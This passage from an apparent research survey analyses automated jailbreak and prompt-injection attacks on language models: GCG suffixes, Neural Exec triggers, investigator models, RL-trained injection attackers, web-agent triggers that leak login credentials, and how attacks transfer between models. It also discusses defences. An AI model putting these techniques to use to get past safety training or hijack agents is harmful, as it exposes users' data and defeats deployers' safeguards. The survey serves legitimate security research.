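But a fixed text produces only one behaviour, so part of the attacker's text has to specify which. With Neural Exec, the attacker specifies it in English, which takes no computation, and the search finds the part that the attacker couldn't write as well by hand. Many software exploits work similarly, with one piece of code that gains control and another that determines how to use it. Being able to replace the second piece doesn't seem to make such an exploit less general.

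The limit raised in this objection is real. The trigger's generality comes from the model's ability to follow instructions, so an attacker can only get what the model would do for its user. Searching separately for each behaviour avoids this limit, at least in principle, because the search can target an output that no instruction reliably produces. The trigger also adds little if the model already obeys bare payloads. It is most useful against models that usually ignore them, but it is also hardest to find for those models.

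### Models trained to separate instructions from data

Liu's triggers usually got past attempts to separate instructions from data in the prompt. Putting quotation marks around the data, warning the model to ignore instructions in it, and repeating the user's request after it all consistently failed. Training is a more serious obstacle because it teaches the model to distinguish instructions from data, which the trigger then has to undo.

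Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues note in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) that two such methods, the instruction hierarchy and SecAlign, had held up well against static attacks (fixed texts that don't adapt to the model). Pasquini and colleagues didn't test a model with this training, so their 91% may not apply to such models.

In the attacks that reached 100% success on Meta-SecAlign-70B, each trigger had to work with only one payload, so the result doesn't show whether one trigger could work with all payloads. Such a trigger has to meet many more conditions with the same few tokens, and Meta-SecAlign's training may have removed the cues that once made this easy. A simple test would be to run the Neural Exec search on Meta-SecAlign, using as the target the answer the model gives when the payload is in its trusted input.

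As a further defence, Pasquini and colleagues suggest encoding the role tags as special tokens that ordinary text can't produce, so that an attacker can't insert a real tag. Near-copies of the tags might still work, though, since the triggers relied on them even when the search couldn't use the real tags.

### Investigator models

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to work backwards from an output to a prompt. They call these models investigators. An investigator receives a target output *y* and writes a prompt *x* that should make another model produce it. The main part of its training objective is

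$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the investigator and $p_m$ the model under attack. For a single target this is the same quantity that GCG optimises, with the sign reversed. But GCG adjusts the tokens of one prompt, whereas this training adjusts the weights of a model that can then write prompts for targets it has never seen.

The researchers first gave ordinary prompts to the target model, collected its responses, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. This taught the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but those prompts did not reliably produce a particular output. The researchers then had it write several prompts for each target output and computed how probable each prompt made that output. They used direct preference optimisation to train the investigator to favour the better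 prompt in each pair. This step needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

Some investigators then learned mainly to ask the model to repeat the target, the same shortcut that the GPT-5.5 agent found for random strings. To get more variety, Li and colleagues ran further training rounds that penalised prompts typical of the earlier rounds. Some later investigators set up a topic or a list that led naturally to the target text.

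They attacked Llama-3.1 8B with four kinds of target. For each one, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the test counted the best.

| Target | Number of targets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| An exact harmful sentence | 574 | 98.8% |
| An answer to a harmful request | 50 | 100% |
| A response that supports a common misconception | 3,600 | 85.2% |
| A response that shows signs of a described mental disorder | 3,804 | 80.7% |

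This is a wide range of behaviours for one method. The result for exact sentences is especially good, because greedy decoding had to produce the whole target. The bottom two rows are less convincing, because Llama-3.1 8B was both the model under attack and the judge, and because some successes came from changing the situation rather than the model's beliefs. For example, to elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued the story. That is a much weaker result than making a model give the false answer to someone who sincerely asks.

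The investigator also wrote the whole user message, so it didn't have to override another person's request or work from inside a document. The experiments are therefore better evidence about jailbreaks than about prompt injections.

No single investigator covered all four rows either. Li and colleagues trained a separate one for each kind of target, using 5,000 examples for harmful sentences or requests. An attacker can reuse a trained investigator for a new sentence of the same kind, but a new kind of behaviour requires more training. For behaviours described in words, another model first writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces that response. Training one model to go straight from description to prompt worked much worse.

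The prompts also worked on some other models. They elicited the harmful sentences 75.8% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 11.9% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude complied with 26% of the harmful requests. Li and colleagues suspected that the real user conversations in the first stage of training contained human-written jailbreaks, so they repeated the experiment with synthetic conversations. Success on Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100%, but on Claude it fell to zero. The method can evidently find attacks on its own target without human examples, but much of the attack material that worked on Claude probably came from people.

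### Attackers trained for prompt injection

Injection gives a trained attacker a less informative signal, because the agent either makes the right tool call or doesn't. Several recent methods use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes *K* texts for the same case, and each text gets a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

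Training then makes texts with a positive advantage more likely. But if all the texts fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This usually happens at the start of training against a well-defended agent.

*Learning to Inject* gets round this with a method called AutoInject. GPT-4o-mini compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective, so even two failures get different scores. The full reward is a weighted sum of this probability, whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and, where the attacker can tell, whether it also completed the user's task. The attacker is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes a suffix to be added after a fixed, plain instruction.

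The researchers tested AutoInject on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Model | Best handwritten template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

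Part of the difference comes from repeated attempts, since AutoInject could make up to 260 per case. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, it succeeded 36.57% of the time. Asking the same small model for suffixes and keeping the best, without the training or the comparisons, succeeded 17.36% of the time, about half as often.

AutoInject trains a language model but doesn't normally produce a reusable attacker. It starts again for every pair of user task and attacker's goal, so the 949 pairs in the full benchmark could take nearly 250,000 queries. In this respect it is closer to GCG than to an investigator.

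The suffixes are sometimes reusable, though. The researchers took suffixes that had worked against GPT-5-nano on five banking tasks and tried them on eight pairs of user task and goal from all four parts of the benchmark. The suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini, but only 10.0% on GPT-5-nano itself. Here the suffix acts as an execution trigger and the plain instruction is the payload. This is some of the best evidence that such triggers exist for newer agents, but it comes from only eight pairs. The attack was also conspicuous on Gemini, which completed the user's task only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack.

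One nonsense pattern recurred in these suffixes and worked for up to 70 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It came from the examples the researchers had given the attacker model, not from training alone.

### Reusable injection attackers

RL-Hammer, the method of Wen and colleagues, is meant to produce an attacker that works on new cases without more training. It trains the attacker against a weaker model as well as the real target, so that some texts succeed from the start. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives rare successes up to about five times their usual weight. It also rewards variety when the attacker's texts become too similar, because the attacker otherwise tends to settle on the few phrases that happened to work.

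Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it on 13 benchmarks that included summarising, retrieval and code completion. This is a demanding test of whether the attacker can handle new user tasks. With ten attempts per case, it had higher success rates than seven other methods. Some of those methods ran a new search for every case, so the trained attacker beat them with much less work per attack.

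Tests of new goals are often weaker. According to *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), the split that comes with RL-Hammer's code combines 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions to make 510 cases, then randomly assigns 310 to training and 100 to testing. Nearly every instruction in the test set must therefore also appear in training, paired with a different user task. A high test score would show that the attacker can reuse what it has learned about familiar goals, but would be little evidence that it can handle new ones.

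These attackers also take a lot of computation to train. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* used five data-centre processors and trained a separate attacker for each target model. In *Heads of Security* (2026), which trained RL-Hammer attackers against models including GPT-5.6-Luna, the standard training run had 1,240 steps with 80 attack attempts each, or 99,200 in total. A method can look worse than it is when it gets less training. *Learning to Inject* reports that its suffixes beat RL-Hammer in several tests of reuse, but it allowed RL-Hammer only 3,900 queries. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that both RL-Hammer and PISmith improved against nearly every defence when they had their full published training.

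### What an attacker can reuse

The methods differ most in what happens when the attacker wants something new.

| Method | What the attacker keeps | What a new behaviour needs | Form of the attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's triggers | A trigger for many contexts | A new gradient search | Gibberish |
| Neural Exec | A trigger for many payloads and contexts | A new sentence | Gibberish around a plain instruction |
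| Investigators | A model for one kind of target | A new prompt from the model, or more training for a new kind of target | Mostly readable sentences |
| RL-Hammer and PISmith | A model that writes injections | A new text from the model | An instruction rewritten by the model |
| AutoInject | Sometimes a suffix | Usually up to 260 more queries | A plain instruction with a learned suffix |

Only Neural Exec was designed to keep the same tokens while the behaviour changes. A trained attacker writes a different text for each behaviour, so it is a general method rather than a general trigger, and most of its computation happens during training. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that token search needs no training and adapts easily to a different goal or model. Training an investigator would be wasteful for a single target sentence, but with thousands of targets, running a separate GCG search for each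 would soon take more compute than training one investigator.

The methods also assume different things about what the attacker knows. The trained attackers in *PISmith* and *Learning to Inject* take the user's task as part of their input and can tailor the text to it. Someone planting text on a public web page wouldn't know that task. Neural Exec assumes the attacker doesn't know it, and trains one trigger over many possible tasks. But its search needs the model's gradients, whereas the other two methods need only the agent's observed behaviour.

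Readable text is harder to filter out. Liu and colleagues concede that their triggers are weak against a perplexity filter, which flags text that is very improbable under a language model. Blocking a list of known triggers would be much less effective, because equally good triggers can have almost no tokens in common. Investigators' prompts are short and mostly read like ordinary language, so a perplexity filter would catch fewer of them. But a readable attack can be recognised by its meaning. For example, anyone who reads a Neural Exec payload can see exactly what the attacker wants.

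## Transfer to new contexts and to other models

A trigger may have to work on requests that the search never used, in surrounding text the attacker can't see, or on a different model. It can do well at one of these and fail completely at another, so saying that an attack "transfers" means little without saying to what.

### New requests

Zou and colleagues used GCG to find one suffix for 25 harmful requests. They scaled each request's gradient to the same length so that no single request could dominate the shortlist of candidate tokens. On 100 requests that the search hadn't used, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, only slightly below its rates of 100% and 88% on the original 25. Any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success.

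On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded more often than suffixes found separately for individual requests, which succeeded 56% of the time. A search over many requests can't lower its loss much with wording that suits only one of them, which may push it towards a more robust suffix. But the shared search also used more computation per suffix, and the two tests used different sets of requests.

A suffix can work on new requests even when it was optimized on only one. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif ran 1,200 GCG searches on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and tested the resulting suffixes on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

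In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that less successful searches seemed to produce more reusable suffixes. They took 15 suffixes, each optimised for a single request on one of five models, and tried them on Mistral-7B with 29 other harmful requests. The suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time overall, with a rate of 71.3% for those with a final loss of 1.5 or more and 46.3% for the rest. The best suffix worked on 93.1% of the requests despite a loss of 2.04. Their explanation is that a long search fits the suffix to the wording of one request, while a less complete search finds a cruder suffix that works more widely.

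This is weak evidence. The three averages agree only if the high-loss group contained just three suffixes, including the 93.1% one. The suffixes also came from different models, so a high loss may partly reflect which model the search attacked. A more direct test in the same paper points slightly the other way. Wertheizer and colleagues stopped searches on Mistral-7B after different numbers of steps and tried the suffixes on eight new requests. Suffixes from 10-step searches succeeded 30% of the time, and those from 500-step searches 36.2%. The difference is only about five attempts in 80, which is little evidence that longer searches help, but suffixes evidently gained most of their ability to transfer within the first ten steps.

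Mistral-7B is also an unusually easy target. In the same experiments, suffixes worked on new requests less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 5.3% of the time on Qwen-1.5-14B. Zou reported 98% on Vicuna, which suggests that searching over many requests at once makes suffixes much more likely to work on new ones, although the two groups judged success differently.

### How a suffix takes over the start of the reply

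Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif also studied the model's internals to see why some suffixes work on more requests than others. A few fixed tokens between the suffix and the reply close the user's message and open the model's turn. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention to the fixed tokens, but jailbreaks failed only occasionally when they blocked attention to the opening words of the reply.

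The suffix does more at those tokens than make the model say "Sure". When the researchers wrote the words of agreement into the reply themselves, blocking the same route still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. They also recorded what attention had delivered to the fixed tokens in a successful attack and copied it into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, with no change to their text.

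To measure how far a suffix takes over, they used the fact that an attention layer's output at any token is a sum of contributions from that token and the earlier ones. If *Y* is the whole sum at the last fixed token, and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a stretch of text *T*, then the dominance of *T* is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to one. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request's score fell sharply. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where the relationship was strongest, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

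Experiments that changed the attention suggest that it helps cause a suffix's success. Adding a reward for attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens raised the average share of requests that a suffix worked on from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, with a smaller gain on Qwen 2.5. As a defence, the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to those tokens. This cut the attacks' success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on general tests of ability by about two points at most.

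All of these attacks were jailbreaks, so it is an open question whether the mechanism could produce other behaviours. Part of it looks useful for prompt injection, because a trigger that suppresses the influence of the user's request on the tokens where the reply begins makes that request easier to override. But the trigger must also supply the content of the reply, or else let a payload influence the reply while still suppressing the user's request. A jailbreak suffix can leave the content to the harmful request, which the model can attend to again once it has started to comply. Dominance measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so a high score doesn't show that a suffix could supply the content itself or suppress the user's request without also suppressing the payload.

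The comparison texts included ordinary commands, such as one to begin the reply with a greeting. These showed no unusual dominance, but they also didn't conflict with the user's request, so a model could obey both. An injection usually conflicts with the request, and may need the kind of takeover that GCG suffixes achieve. Researchers could check this by running a Neural Exec trigger and computing separate scores for the trigger, the payload and the user's request.

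### New surrounding text

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* tested triggers placed in web pages against an agent running Llama-3.1-8B. The agent reads a page as an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page's code, and replies with a command such as a click on a numbered element. Some searches used the usual summed loss over many prompts, which differed in either the user's goal or the page. Searching for a trigger for one page and one user goal usually took a few hours, or under an hour if the starting text already contained the target command. This again shows how much it helps when the model can copy the target from the trigger.

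In one experiment, the page stayed the same and only the user's goal changed. For each of five real websites, the researchers searched over 25 goals and tested the trigger on 200 others. The target commands were:

- on a chess site, to decline the task with a message about cheating
- on a games site, to click a link to a blog
- on a tour company's site, to click a banner advertisement
- on a Norwegian government site, to click a link to a Twitter account
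- on Google Translate, to close the tab

An attack counted as a success if the browser software carried out the target command. The advertisement had the lowest success rate, at 83%. On the chess site, the success rate was much higher than the share of replies that matched the target exactly. This was mainly because the model often used double quotation marks where the target had single ones, and the software accepted both.

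Some failures occurred when the goal pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking the logo to return to the home page. The model was presumably too likely to take that action for the trigger to override it. In others, the model first reasoned about the goal, as its instructions suggested, and never produced the target command.

The other experiment varied the page and targeted a command that sent the user's name and password to an outsider. The researchers put the trigger in a pop-up box, as if a malicious browser extension had inserted it, and searched for its text using eight real login pages. The agent leaked both the name and the password on seven of those eight pages, but on only three of 11 new ones. It leaked at least one of the two on six of the new pages.

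The numbers are small, but the drop is large, even though login pages are much more alike than web pages in general. The seven successes show that the model could produce the command, so the failures are more likely due to the unfamiliar text. Eight pages may be too few to search over, since the Neural Exec search used about a million combinations of prompts and documents. The first experiment is more relevant to an attacker who controls one page and wants the attack to work on every visitor, and its results favor the attacker.

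The researchers also tried the triggers from the first experiment on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and none of them transferred.

### New models

Other attacks that aim at a particular output have also transferred poorly. Bailey's image hijacks never worked on a model that the search hadn't used, and Neural Exec triggers that started from random tokens usually did poorly on other models. The main evidence that text found by search can transfer between models comes from jailbreaks.

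Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna at once, adding the losses from both models. For one suffix they also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then used 388 new harmful requests to test the suffixes on closed models.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
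| Best suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures are in the bottom row, which counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked on it. One of the four was the other three joined together. This long suffix alone worked 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification. The figures for PaLM 2 also allow eight replies per attempt. A single short suffix worked less than half the time on every closed model, though still far more often than the request alone.

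Running the search for too long could also reduce transfer. Over 500 steps, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. This supports the idea that a long search overfits, though here to the source models rather than to one request. Zou and colleagues suggested that transfer to GPT models was relatively good because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

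Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated these searches on the same groups of source models and tried the triggers on 13 open models. They judged the replies with a safety classifier and measured the gain in each model's success rate over its rate without a trigger. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The test used the same requests as the search, so only the change of model can explain the failures.

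The models that best resisted triggers had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had only learned to imitate good replies were much more vulnerable, even when they refused harmful requests that had no trigger. OpenChat-3.5 was an exception, an imitation-trained model on which triggers also failed. On most of the imitation-trained models, a trigger that worked on the requests used to find it also worked on new requests from five other test sets, but such success is a poor guide to whether a trigger will work on new models.

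Meade and colleagues also ran searches directly on the preference-trained models. Triggers found on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer to the 13B model in the same family, or the reverse. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the triggers often barely worked on the model they were found on. Three triggers found on the 13B model raised its success rate by an average of only four percentage points. These results are hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for the 7B model, but the two studies used different judges and different requests, and Meade's searches stopped after at most 24 hours.

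The two papers disagree more about the word "universal" than about the data. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG rarely finds triggers for preference-trained models that transfer consistently, not that none exist. Better search methods have since appeared, but reaching a lower loss on the source model doesn't necessarily make triggers transfer better, as the long runs on Vicuna and Guanaco showed.

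Wertheizer and colleagues compared how similarly pairs of models represented harmful requests with how often GCG attacks transferred between them. The rank correlation was 0.91 within a family of models but −0.34 between families, where more similar pairs had slightly less transfer. Similar representations may therefore explain transfer within a family, but not from an open model to an unrelated closed one.

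### The refusal direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in how models represent refusal. Earlier work had found that adding a particular vector to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting the vector makes it refuse harmful ones less often. Researchers compute this refusal direction, *v*, as the model's average internal state on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. For a request with internal state *a*, and state *a′* once the suffix follows it, the suffix's push away from refusal is

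$$\Delta = \langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle.$$

The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small models and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests. Suffixes that pushed a model further away from refusal tended to succeed more often on all four models. In a statistical model combining several properties of the request and the suffix, this push was the strongest predictor of success on three of them. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how strongly the request activated refusal before the suffix was added. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted very little about whether a suffix would transfer between them. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

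Most of this evidence concerns new requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes transfer between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Suffixes found on Llama worked fairly often on Qwen, and those with a bigger push did better. Suffixes found on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama, so there were too few successes to analyse.

The push is probably a cause of transfer, but it is hard to exploit. Rewarding it during searches on Llama 3.2 raised average success from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but success fell below 1.4% when the reward was too strong.

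Refusal may well be a special case for transfer between models. Developers train most chat models to refuse much the same requests, so a suffix that weakens refusal in one model faces a similar obstacle in the next. A trigger for a particular link or tool call has no such shared obstacle to remove. It has to steer the model towards one output out of an enormous number, and different models may need quite different text for that.

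The same execution trigger might work on several models, as a jailbreak suffix can, if those models represent the distinction between users' instructions and outside data along a single direction, as they do with refusal. The trigger could then make each model treat a payload as a user's instruction. This is speculation, since these studies measured only refusal. The defence in *AnchorRep* cut the success of reused jailbreak suffixes on Mistral from 51.3% to 1.8%. It may not work against execution triggers, because it changes how a model represents harmful requests, and an injected order to forward an email may not look like one.

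### Deployed systems

The largest test of transfer on current commercial agents used attacks that people wrote. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran each one in its original scenario on the 13 competition models and two others. They left out scenarios that needed images for models that can't read them. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

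Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between Llama and Qwen, although their attacks were gibberish jailbreaks and these were readable injections. Attacks that get past strong training apparently rely on weaknesses that less protected models share.

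These rates may be inflated because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, and 44 attacks is a small sample. The reruns also kept each scenario fixed, so they tested new models but not new surrounding text. The simulation template, which worked in 21 scenarios, is better evidence of transfer to new scenarios, but all 63 attacks in that group came from a single participant.

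The human attackers and the automatic searches seem to have found some of the same weaknesses. Fake formatting markers and fake messages from the user or the assistant were among the strategies that transferred best, with success rates of around 30%. Neural Exec's search produced near-copies of role tags on its own.

Recent scores from developers also largely measure transfer. According to TechFeed, the Gray Swan benchmark behind Opus 5's 2.0% score uses 1,130 broadly effective attacks in 28 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against Opus 4.8. People probably wrote most of these attacks, since Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes that also worked on the competition. A low score on a fixed collection shows that attacks known to work elsewhere rarely work on the new model, but not how the model would fare against an attack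 developed specifically against it.

Attacks also succeed more often when they can be repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older Gray Swan benchmark, on which very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The scores for Opus 5 come from a different benchmark, so they can't be compared directly with these figures, and they don't cover more than 15 attempts. Newer tests give people more chances to adapt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for injections against agents as companies deploy them.

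There is less evidence about how well attacks found by automated search work on deployed models. In a small test, the suffixes that AutoInject learned against GPT-5-nano worked about half the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a Neural Exec trigger helped hijack the model on Apple devices. Dziemian and colleagues also mention Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan used in evaluations of frontier models. None of this shows that a gibberish trigger found on an open model would work on a current frontier agent. An attacker who needs gradients has to search on an open model, and open models were generally less robust in the competition. The attack would then have to transfer from a less robust model to a more robust one, and human-written attacks did worst in that direction.
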